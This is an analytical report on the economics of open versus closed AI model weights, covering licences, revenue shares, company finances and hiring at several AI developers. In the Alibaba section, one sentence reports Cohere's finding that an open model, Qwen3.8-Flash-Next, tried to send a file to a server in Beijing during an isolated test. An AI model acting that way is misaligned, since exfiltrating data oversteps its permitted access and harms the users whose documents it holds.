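| MCP-Atlas (choosing and using software tools) | 89.2 | All lower |
| JobBench (agent tasks) | 61.8 | Inkling 31.1; Nemotron 3 Ultra 27.2 |

Inkling comes from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and Nemotron from Nvidia. Customers could already download a Chinese model that was better at coding than Meta's, so Meta had no coding lead to charge for, but it did give up a lead in tool use.

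The licence lets Meta keep part of the income from the model. As Riley explains, developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their software, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once the company's revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot had set the same threshold for Kimi K3 in July. Products built on Meta's model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

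Kitson connects the release with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. This could be a reason to publish Glimmer, whose Apache licence does not restrict use or resale. It is a weaker explanation for Muse Spark Open, whose licence restricts both and so would probably not qualify as open source. The exemption also does not cover models that pose systemic risks, whatever their licence.

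### Which of Meta's reasons changed

Zuckerberg still wants Meta not to depend on a rival, but that no longer requires Meta to release anything. Meta can run its assistant on Muse Wonder without asking OpenAI or Apple for a model. The weak point in the 2024 argument was always the step from owning a model to publishing it, which relied on the fear that Meta would miss out on tools that others built if it kept Llama closed.

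The fear now looks exaggerated. On the day of its release, Muse Spark Open ran on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and on vLLM, llama.cpp and other widely used programs that also run many other developers' models. The industry has standardised its tools without settling on a single family of models, so Meta could start again from scratch with Muse, keep it closed for half a year, and still release it with support from existing tools. Zuckerberg's condition that Meta's models be open generation after generation no longer holds anyway.

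Wang still hopes that others will build on Meta's work. He expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and would welcome foreign organisations adopting its core principles. But this would benefit the United States at least as much as Meta, and is harder to turn into lower costs.

Outside improvements should still save Meta something, but less when its best service runs on a different model from the one outsiders can study. A general method for faster inference may carry over to Wonder, but a fix for a fault specific to Spark may not.

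The clearest reversal is that Meta had no model sales to lose in 2024, but by October 2026 it was selling access to Wonder. Meta may have closed its best models in order to sell them. The timing fits, since it offered selected partners a private API on the day it launched the closed Muse Spark. But safety concerns would produce much the same pattern, because the model worth most to customers is often also the one that could do most harm. We cannot tell from Meta's record how much each reason mattered. The record does show that Meta's commitment to openness did not cover its strongest model once the company had something to sell.

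Zuckerberg has given up some of his control over release decisions. Under a change announced in August, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This makes it harder for one enthusiastic person to release an unsafe model. However, the directors' role covers safety, and Zuckerberg did not say in the essay that they would require Meta to publish a model that meets the criteria.

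### Alibaba's path from free models to cloud sales

Alibaba has a clearer reason to give away models, since it sells the computing power that every user of a model needs. Suppose a company downloads a small Qwen model and builds a customer-service tool on it. If the tool does well, the company will need more computers, which it can rent from Alibaba Cloud. There it can also call a larger Qwen model through an API and buy storage and databases. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said publicly that open models lead to more applications, and that applications need cloud computing. RedMonk, an outside observer, also concludes that Alibaba uses its strength in models to bring customers to its cloud.

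Alibaba reported cloud revenue of 39.8 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2025, up 34% on the year before and about 16% of the group's total. It said revenue from AI-related products had at least doubled year on year for the ninth quarter in a row. These figures are consistent with Tsai's account, but they do not show how much of the growth came from releasing Qwen. Companies across China were buying more computing for AI, and many would have rented it from the country's largest cloud provider whether or not Qwen was free.

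Alibaba usually gives away its smaller models and sells access to the "Max" ones, which suits a cloud company. A developer can try a small model for free on a single machine, and by the time the project needs the largest one, the code already works with Qwen.

But customers who download Qwen don't have to run it on Alibaba Cloud. Another cloud company can host the same weights, and Alibaba then gets nothing. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reports that, until then, customers paid to use Qwen on Alibaba Cloud but generally owed no fee for running most of the open models in their own data centres.

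### The planned revenue share

According to TechNode, Alibaba was planning in early August 2026 to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open model. It was still negotiating and had not settled on a percentage. A week later it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. RedMonk reports that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version under the permissive Apache licence and the full 2.4-trillion-parameter model under a licence that restricts commercial use.

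The split depends on where Alibaba can collect fees. People can run a 27-billion-parameter model on one good chip, so hosting companies earn relatively little from it, and Alibaba would have trouble charging the people who run it themselves. Most users of the full model have to rent it from a hosting company, and a licence can require that company to pay. Meta made the same division between Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

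An example with invented numbers shows why a cloud company might want such a share. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt a free model and each spends $50,000 a year renting computers to run it. Alibaba Cloud wins 30% of these customers, with the rest going to rival clouds, and keeps a fifth of what its customers pay as profit.

| Policy | Companies using the model | Alibaba's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
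| Free weights | 1,000 | $3 million |
| Free weights, with 10% of rival hosts' revenue | 1,000 | $6.5 million |
| The same charge, after half the users leave | 500 | $3.25 million |
| Closed, with Alibaba as the only host | 300 | $3 million |
| Closed, with Alibaba as the only host | 650 | $6.5 million |

The charge more than doubles Alibaba's profit if no users leave, and still raises it if half do. Closing the model earns more than giving it away if more than 300 of the 1,000 companies stay, and more than the revenue share if more than 650 stay.

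The result depends on how many adopters choose Alibaba Cloud. In a country where only 5% do, free weights would bring in $500,000, and Alibaba would earn more from a closed model if it kept more than 50 of the 1,000 customers. The cloud motive for openness is therefore strongest at home, where Alibaba can expect to win much of the extra business. Abroad, a popular free model mainly brings business to other companies' clouds. The example leaves out any benefit from outside improvements or national prestige, and it assumes that Alibaba can enforce its licence.

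### Why did Alibaba keep Qwen4-Max closed?

On 16 November 2026, three months after releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. According to Stan, API access costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, slightly more than Meta charged for Muse Spark. The model is also available in Alibaba's own apps.

Qwen4-Max's test results are too mixed to show a large lead over free models, which would have helped explain the decision. Stan reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests. On DeepSWE, another coding test, it scored 75.7, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But Alibaba's charts also include Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in the same month, so customers could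 probably download a better model for some kinds of work.

Qwen4-Max's lower cost may be a stronger reason to keep it closed than its scores. On an internal Alibaba test of office work, the average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba had published the weights, rival clouds could have offered customers the same saving without much new hardware, since the two models have the same number of parameters. Keeping the model closed lets Alibaba use the saving to undercut competitors or keep it as profit. The break-even formula leaves out this advantage because it measures only a lead in quality, though buyers will also pay for a model that does the same work for less than half the price.

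This explanation is an inference from prices and test results. Before Qwen4-Max came out, RedMonk suggested that uncertain economics might explain developers' moves from open to closed licences, but that is also an inference. At the launch, Alibaba itself stressed the model's usefulness at work and its safety. It said it had kept training data for defensive cybersecurity, removed data that would improve attack skills, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

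These changes came after the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Closing the weights would be an odd response to worries about such transfers, because a company can block them when it runs an open model on its own machines, but it has to send Alibaba every document it gives to Qwen4-Max.

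Alibaba could still release the weights later. By RedMonk's count, Chinese developers usually release weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, and Alibaba took ten days with Qwen3.8-Max. But Meta took six months to release the weights for a version of Muse Spark. A late release would let Alibaba sell the model while it was new, then use it to attract developers once a successor was ready.

### Nvidia's interest in everyone's models

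Nvidia publishes a family of open models called Nemotron. According to RedMonk, the company wants to sell as much hardware as possible, and the profit on its chips can cover the cost of the models. A hospital or factory that would never train its own model can adapt Nemotron and buy or rent Nvidia chips to run it.

Alibaba loses the benefit of a free model whenever the user picks another cloud. That choice affects Nvidia less, because most large clouds use its chips, so it can still earn money when the customer uses Amazon, Microsoft or their own data centre. It loses out only when the user runs the model on another maker's chip. That does happen, as Muse Spark Open's support for AMD, Apple and Intel hardware shows. Sun Microsystems ran a similar risk when it promoted Java. Nvidia can reduce the risk by designing Nemotron to run especially well on its own chips.

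For the same reason, Nvidia gains from other companies' open models. When the White House floated a ban on Chinese models in July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to publish a letter against restricting open models. RedMonk reports that 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. A ban would have given people one less reason to buy Nvidia's chips, whereas a company that sold access to models might have welcomed losing cheap competitors.

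Nvidia probably pays to make its own models as insurance. If other developers close their models, or governments restrict the Chinese ones, businesses that want to run AI on their own hardware will still have Nemotron. It doesn't have to be the best model available for this purpose, and by Meta's JobBench figures it is far from the best.

Cheaper AI can also hurt a chip company. In January 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released the weights of a strong and inexpensive model, Nvidia's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars. Investors feared that developers would buy fewer chips if they could do more with each one. If a new model needs half as much computing for each answer, Nvidia sells more chips only if people ask for more than twice as many answers. By releasing open models, Nvidia is betting that lower costs will increase use enough to raise chip sales.

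## How do Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai earn money from models they give away?

Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai are start-ups whose main product is AI models. They have no advertising or chip business to fund free models, so they have to earn money from models that anyone can download.

A start-up can charge for some uses of a model it gives away, and for services related to it. The largest models need a rack of servers, so most users would rather pay someone else, such as the developer, to run them. A bank or ministry that wants a model on its own machines may pay the developer to install, adapt and maintain it. The developer can also sell access for a few weeks before publishing the weights, or charge companies that resell the model.

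Z.ai is the only one of the three that is publicly traded, so its accounts show most clearly how much such sales bring in.

### Z.ai's income and losses

Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, kept its flagship GLM-4 closed in 2024 and gave away only smaller models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and in July Z.ai published the weights of its new flagship, GLM-4.5, under the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai probably changed course because of R1, since a closed model earns little once customers can download one that is as good. Kotasthane and colleagues describe the same pattern among smaller Chinese start-ups, which often tried to charge for closed models before they had to adapt.

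Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) and Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) report its results for the first half of the year. Gross margin in the table is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as computing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan (about $140 million) |
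| Share of revenue from API access | 15% | 86.5% |
| Gross margin on API access | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Gross margin overall | 50% | 26.4% |
| Research and development | 1.6 billion yuan | 2.13 billion yuan |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan |

The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, and it grew.

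Customers kept paying Z.ai to run its models after it opened the flagship. API income rose from about 29 million yuan to 825 million. Huxiu attributes the growth to coding, where AI agents read and write enormous amounts of text. According to iFeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026), Z.ai also cut its processing cost per token by 80% from the start of the year. A developer that can cut costs that fast should be able to compete with outside hosts, even though they have the same weights. The accounts don't show how much of the growth came from openness, because demand for AI coding also rose at companies that keep their models closed.

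Private installations used to be Z.ai's main business, but their revenue fell by a fifth, to about 130 million yuan. By a rough calculation from the margins above, Z.ai kept about 59% of installation revenue after direct costs in early 2025 and about 38% in early 2026. Installations are more profitable per yuan of revenue than API access, but each one takes staff time, while one hosted model can serve millions of users.

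Gross profit covered only 12% of research spending in the first half of 2026, but sales have grown very quickly since. Huxiu reports that management put annual recurring revenue at $1.6 billion in August, which is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve. One month is weak evidence for a full year, but if sales stayed at August's level and the API margin didn't change, gross profit would be almost $400 million a year, or over 60% of research spending at the first half's rate.

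Until then, investors cover the shortfall, and they have been generous. Z.ai sold shares at HK$116.20 in January, and they closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, even after falling 60% from their June peak.

### Mistral's changing licences

Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, became known for models that anyone could use for any purpose. It has since changed its terms several times.

| Date | Model | Terms |
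|---|---|---|
| September and December 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Weights for research only |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT, with exceptions for companies with large revenue |

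Large 2 was a compromise. Willison explains in *Mistral Large 2* that researchers could download and change the model, but businesses had to use it through Mistral's paid API. Researchers could therefore test it and write about it without costing Mistral any sales.

Large 3 fits the break-even formula well. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia chips, then gave it away under a licence that lets any cloud company resell it. In its launch announcement, Mistral said the model was on a par with the best open-weight models and ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Mistral therefore had little or no lead over its rivals to charge for.

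Four months later Mistral switched from Apache 2.0 to a new licence for Medium 3.5, according to The Decoder, a German technology news site. The model has 128 billion parameters and does the work of three earlier models in Mistral's chat assistant and coding agent. The new licence allows commercial use, except by companies with large revenue. A big bank would probably need its own agreement with Mistral, even to run the model only for its staff. Under Moonshot's K3 licence, the bank would pay nothing for that kind of internal use.

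Mistral appears to depend much more on large organisations, such as banks, than on hobbyists. Large organisations, unlike hobbyists, can afford to run a 128-billion-parameter model themselves. According to Reuters reporters Howcroft and Landauro, Mistral has more than 125 customers, who can download its open models and customise them on their own servers. In September 2026 it expected its annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by December. If all of that came from 125 customers, it would average $8 million per customer. The true average is probably lower, because the count seems unlikely to include everyone who pays for a chat subscription or a little API use.

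A bank that could download Small 4 for free might still pay Mistral, partly because the bank's engineers may not know how to run a model well or train it on the bank's documents, and the people who built it do. Models are also replaced quickly. Mistral (2026) has marked Medium 3.5, released on 28 April, as deprecated, and tells developers to use Large 4 for new work. A customer's copy keeps running, but a customer who wants Mistral to test and install the next version has a reason to keep paying.

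The restrictive licence may limit how widely Mistral's model is used. Hugging Face's page for Medium 3.5 showed about 91,000 downloads in a month but no outside company hosting the model. By contrast, seven companies were selling Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot released it. The licence may have deterred hosts, or demand may have been too low.

Mistral is also starting to sell computing power. In August 2026 it announced a service that runs models in the customer's own region, for customers who want to keep their data in Europe without owning servers. Howcroft and Landauro report that Microsoft had agreed in July to spend billions on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. The more Mistral relies on income from computing, the more its motives resemble Alibaba's, because its free models then also advertise its data centres.

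Mistral can afford to build its models thanks to investors, who put in €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). Samsung led the round. Mistral appeals to governments and investors partly because it is European.

### How Moonshot went from closed to open

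Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted so few users that the company decided to release later models with open weights. This fits Yang Zhilin's remark in August 2025 that open weights helped Moonshot find customers.

The licence for Kimi K2, released a month earlier, suited Moonshot, which needed to be noticed. It required no payment, only that very large products display the name "Kimi K2". According to Interconnected, almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot before programmers there began using its models. A year later, K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*.

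Fame also helped Moonshot raise money. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* puts its valuation at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion in July 2026, after K3. By October it was around $50 billion, and the company was preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*). Annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March and $300 million by mid-June. But the $50 billion valuation is more than 160 times the June figure, so investors will expect Moonshot to find new income.

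One source of revenue is selling access to a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. At June's rate of sales, it would take in only about $9 million in those eleven days, but sales rose sharply after the launch. Two days after the launch, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, said on social media that recurring revenue from businesses had grown several times over. Customers who sign up during the eleven days may also stay after the weights are released, and their later spending is probably worth more than the early sales.

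However, Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to buy, so it stopped accepting new subscriptions for a time after the launch and kept its computers for existing customers. Interconnected sees this as a reason to release open weights, since other companies can serve the customers Moonshot turns away.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject a shortage of computing power as the general explanation for Chinese open models. They point out that China's cloud companies have had spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has the most chips, also releases the most models. This is a good argument for China as a whole, but Moonshot could still run short of chips while its rivals had some to spare. Spare capacity elsewhere makes a deal more attractive, because a cloud company with idle chips can run K3 and pay Moonshot for the right to do so.

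### What the K3 licence asks of hosts

The licence requires such a deal from any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and exceeds the $20 million revenue threshold. Moonshot AI defines this business as giving outsiders access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. An app that uses K3 inside a feature doesn't count, and neither does a marketplace that only passes requests to other hosts.

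A company that does count needs an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", which covers more than hosting. Amazon could not put K3 into its shopping app without one, but a retailer of the same size with no hosting business could. The rule also covers modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones. Customers who use K3 through a host that Moonshot has certified don't have to display its name, which gives them a small reason to choose a host that pays.

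In August 2026, Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that the three American cloud companies would earn from K3. The talks were at an early stage. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with smaller hosts, and the Chinese company Chinasoft International said in July that it had one.

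Suppose a cloud company sells $50 million of access to K3 in a year. At the full 30%, it pays Moonshot $15 million, and its profit is whatever remains of the other $35 million after computing costs.

| Computing costs as a share of sales | Host's profit with no fee | Host's profit after paying 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $30 million | $15 million |
| 60% | $20 million | $5 million |
| 75% | $12.5 million | −$2.5 million |

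At Z.ai, the direct costs of providing API access take up about 75% of API revenue. A host with similar costs would lose money if it paid Moonshot 30% of its revenue, so Moonshot can get its full share only from hosts that run K3 cheaply or charge a lot for it. According to Willison, Moonshot and most hosts charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those prices are fairly high, but K3 is unusually large and expensive to run.

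The arrangement looks better for Moonshot. If it sold the same $50 million of access itself at Z.ai's margin, it would keep about $12 million after direct costs, less than the $15 million fee. It would therefore gain from the arrangement even if all the host's customers had left Moonshot's own service. At a 50% margin, Moonshot would lose 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales that moved to the host and receive only 30 cents in fees. It would then gain only if less than 60% of the host's sales would otherwise have gone to Moonshot.

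Even so, $15 million is only 5% of Moonshot's recurring revenue in June. Hosts would have to sell $1 billion of access a year for a 30% fee to match that revenue.

Collecting the money may also be difficult. Moonshot can't see how many tokens a host processes, and one of Reuters' sources said that usage audits, the size of the split and access to data were all unresolved. Interconnected also points to a risk that the US government could block contracts with Moonshot. The government has clearer powers over business transactions than over the use of free weights, which is hard to prohibit because American companies can download them without dealing with Moonshot.

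### The precedent of MongoDB

Software companies faced the same problem before AI companies did. MongoDB used to publish its popular database under an open-source licence, so cloud companies could sell it as an online service without paying MongoDB. In October 2018 it changed the licence to require anyone offering the database as a service to publish the source code of everything used to run that service, including backup and monitoring tools. Large cloud companies were unlikely to agree to this, so in practice they had to buy a commercial licence or do without new versions.

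Three months later Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database that accepted many of MongoDB's commands. MongoDB prospered anyway, because many customers preferred to buy the hosted service from the company that made the database.

Moonshot's licence explicitly requires resellers to make a deal with the company, while MongoDB's set a condition that nobody wanted to meet. Neither licence targets ordinary users. Older versions of both companies' products stay available on their original terms, so Moonshot can't apply the K3 rule to K2.

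A cloud company can escape Moonshot's terms more easily than Amazon escaped MongoDB's, because it can offer another open model instead of building a replacement. Suppose the best model with no resale fee sells for $1.00 per unit of use, K3 sells for $1.20, and they cost the same to run. After paying Moonshot 30%, the cloud company would have 84 cents left from each unit of K3, so it would rather sell the other model and keep the full $1.00. At these prices, Moonshot could charge at most about 17%. For the company to accept a 30% fee, K3 would have to sell for about $1.43.

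A host may accept a worse deal than this, since customers who insist on K3 would otherwise go to a competitor. But the example shows that the break-even formula still applies under a revenue-sharing licence. How much the developer can charge depends on its lead, now measured against the best model that hosts can resell without paying its developer.

Developers therefore benefit from each other's licence restrictions. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has the same $20 million threshold, and Alibaba has sought a share of large users' revenue from its models. Each of these restrictions leaves hosts with fewer good models they can sell access to without paying the developer, so other developers can charge more. A single strong model released under Apache 2.0 would remove much of this advantage.

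### Does distillation make models cheap enough to give away?

A developer may avoid much of the expense of training by distilling a stronger model, which means training on answers obtained through its API instead of finding or creating good examples itself. If a leading model cost $15 per million output tokens, the price of K3, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $150,000. The developer still has to do a full training run, which may cost $200 million, but the answers may make the resulting model much better.

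Kotasthane and colleagues name distillation and efficient design as the two main reasons Chinese models cost less to train. They cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, which leaves out the cost of the base model it started from. They also quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who says that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American ones spend on training. Chinese developers also save money by building on each other's published models instead of repeating the same work.

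The US government has accused Moonshot of going further than this. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to develop K3. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over such practices. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and told the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that it came from original changes to the model's architecture.

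The public evidence is suggestive but weak. Kotasthane and colleagues report that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. That could result from deliberate distillation, but any developer that trains on web pages will also pick up some text that Claude wrote. They also cite a finding that Kimi K2 behaves more like Claude Sonnet 4.5 in agent tasks than some Claude models behave like each other. The first version of K2 came out before Sonnet 4.5, so it can't have been trained on that model's output, but it could have been trained on an earlier Claude's. Kratsios said the government had information of its own.

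Even if the accusation is true, a low training cost doesn't explain why a company gives the finished model away, because the company has already spent that money by then. It does help explain why followers build so many models, including ones they expect to earn little from.

Distillation does not appear to have made these companies' work cheap. Z.ai spent more than twice its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. Distillation also does not reduce the cost of running a model. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May, but two months later it did not have enough computers to serve its new customers.

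The larger effect of distillation is probably that it shrinks developers' leads. If every follower can learn from the same few closed models, their models will end up about equally good, and none will have much of a lead over the best free one. Keeping the weights secret also protects a lead less well when competitors can distil the model through its API. Both effects reduce the income a developer could earn from a closed model, so it gives up less by releasing the weights.

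## Does openness attract researchers and trust?

DeepSeek publishes its best models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use or resell them without paying. It has no large cloud business like Alibaba's, and it does not ask hosts for a share of their revenue as Moonshot does. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has defended openness partly as a way to earn respect and keep a good research team together. Open weights can also reassure customers who would not send their documents to a company in China.

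### A laboratory that a hedge fund paid for

Before DeepSeek, Liang built High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models. High-Flyer had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and it paid for DeepSeek when Liang founded the company in 2023. According to labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), Liang met investors briefly that year, but he proposed a cap on their returns and none of them invested.

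In July 2024 a Chinese interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, whether he planned to raise money. He did not. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, in ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*. DeepSeek sold API access at a small profit, but Liang said winning users was not the main purpose. He wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A start-up whose investors wanted quick returns would have struggled to treat sales as secondary.

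The interviewer also asked what would protect DeepSeek if anyone could copy its inventions. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He sees a company's lasting advantage as its team, which learns from its work and can produce the next invention. He said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, that its engineers find it satisfying when others follow their work, and that the company earns respect.

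The weakest part of this argument is the claim that developers lose nothing by publishing. Temporary protection can still be worth a lot, which is why Zuckerberg values even a two-month lead. Liang said something similar about Nvidia in the same interview, that technology has no secrets but takes time and money to copy. Publishing a model saves rivals some of both. DeepSeek could overlook this disadvantage in 2024 because High-Flyer was funding it.

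Having a strong team is also not in itself a reason to publish, since OpenAI and Anthropic have strong teams too. Liang's case for openness therefore depends on whether the respect and satisfaction from publishing help DeepSeek hire and keep people.

### What changed when DeepSeek raised money

In mid-2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, reports that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang supplied 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state AI fund 1 billion. At the reported valuation, the outside investors' 30 billion yuan would buy about 7% of the company, so they probably cannot outvote Liang.

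Liang answered investors' questions for about four hours in May, and what appears to be a transcript leaked in July. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, published translated extracts, which Liang has not confirmed. They show a change in DeepSeek's finances but not in its main aim:

| | July 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside money | No plans in the short term | First round of over 50 billion yuan |
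| Revenue | Selling cloud services is not the main goal | DeepSeek must earn money to survive, and could live off API sales if research stalled |
| Main aim | AGI | AGI |
| Openness | Will not switch to closed models | Likely to keep its most advanced models open |

The last entry for 2026 comes from The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). "Likely" is weaker than the unqualified promise of 2024, but a second-hand account of a leaked transcript is poor evidence for such a small difference in wording. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) gives the promise some independent support, reporting that Liang pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open models.

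DeepSeek has also acted on the promise by releasing V4 under the MIT licence in April. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that other Chinese laboratories were moving away from openness at the time. But DeepSeek's researchers put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, so Liang has not yet had to decide whether to release the weights of the world's best model.

He may find that decision harder than he expected in 2024. He told investors that DeepSeek's next model is meant first to help the company build the one after it. If that works, publishing the model would give every competitor the same help.

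DeepSeek's sales are growing too. Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. In July, Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), reporters at The Information, put the company's annualised revenue at $400 million or more. They attribute the fundraising to alarm at Mythos, a closed Anthropic model. DeepSeek was preparing to list on the stock market, but it paused a second funding round after the leak. Fan and Li report that it did so partly because the leak frustrated Liang.

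### How publication could help a company hire

A researcher at a closed laboratory may do excellent work that nobody outside can see, whereas DeepSeek publishes papers that name its researchers and releases models that others can download to check that they perform as described. If others adopt a method, the researcher becomes known for it. Engineers who have built on a DeepSeek model also know the company's strengths before they apply and are familiar with its technology when they arrive.

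Most of the credit comes from the paper, though, and a company can publish a paper without the weights. Releasing the weights adds proof that the method works and lets outsiders build on it. But a company that releases them to attract researchers gives away a finished product as well as an idea.

It is unclear whether Liang's 2024 remark about giving back referred to recruitment. Fortune (2025) translates him as saying that giving back "attracts talent", whereas in ChinaTalk's version he mentions only a cultural attraction for the company. When the interviewer asked how a company with so little publicity could attract the best people, Liang said they came for the hardest problems. He didn't mention open source.

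The leaked transcript is clearer about keeping staff. Liang says that open source and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together, according to the translation used in kuber.studio's blog post *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*. He recalls many employees cheering in the company chat when DeepSeek once cut a model's price by three quarters. People who joined to make AI widely available would presumably mind if DeepSeek closed its models. But Liang had good reason to tell new investors that his staff were happy, and we have only his word for their motives.

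### What happened after Meta released Llama

Habibi's study of why companies open their models also tested whether an open release stimulates research. Meta made its first Llama model available to researchers on 24 February 2023. Habibi used their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to measure whether they then did more work. Publications appear too slowly to show a change within weeks, so Habibi used them only to identify the researchers.

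The study followed about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models. It compared them with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular software projects outside AI. Habibi calculated how far each person's weekly activity, such as changing code or reviewing others' changes, departed from their average before the release.

Activity among the language-model researchers fell in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. Activity then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. In the main estimate, it more than doubled relative to the comparison group. Estimates range from increases of 40% to 140%, depending on method and period. When Habibi counted only changes to public code, the increase was clear among academics but not among researchers in industry.

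Llama's release may not explain the whole increase. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and interest in language models was growing fast. That boom would have raised activity much more among language-model researchers than among programmers outside AI, so comparing the two groups cannot separate its effect from Llama's. Activity was already rising moderately before the release, and Habibi allowed for that trend. Habibi also checked a shorter period that ended before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and found a smaller but still significant increase. Habibi nevertheless disclaims any strong causal conclusion, and had no data on who used Llama.

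Even if Llama caused the whole increase, that would not show that Meta could hire better people. Habibi left Meta's employees out of the study, so the extra work came from people outside the company. A student who becomes an expert by experimenting with Llama can take that skill to OpenAI or Google. To show a hiring benefit, we would need to know whether more good candidates applied to Meta, or accepted its offers, because it published weights. Moonshot's move to open models in 2025 and Meta's closed launch of Muse Spark in 2026 would be useful tests, but only the companies know who turned down their offers.

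### Who stays at DeepSeek and who leaves

The best public data on DeepSeek's researchers come from its papers. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, Hoover Institution, 2026) examines who wrote the seven main ones. The first five papers had 223 authors in total, and all seven together have 356. A core group of 31 people worked on every paper.

These figures show that DeepSeek has found plenty of new contributors. They are a weaker guide to how many it has kept, because people who leave stay in the count. DeepSeek's researchers have gained recognition: their median citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year. Johnston and Zegart attribute part of this rise to how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. So publication seems to bring researchers the credit that is supposed to attract them to DeepSeek.

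The same credit helps competitors identify researchers to hire. *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (The Star, 2026) reported in January that DeepSeek seemed to have kept all 18 core scientists behind R1. By April, Guo Daya, one of R1's main authors, had joined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which keeps its leading models closed. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cited a report that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. A vice-president at ByteDance's Chinese business denied the figure and said that Guo had no special terms (Yicai Global, 2026).

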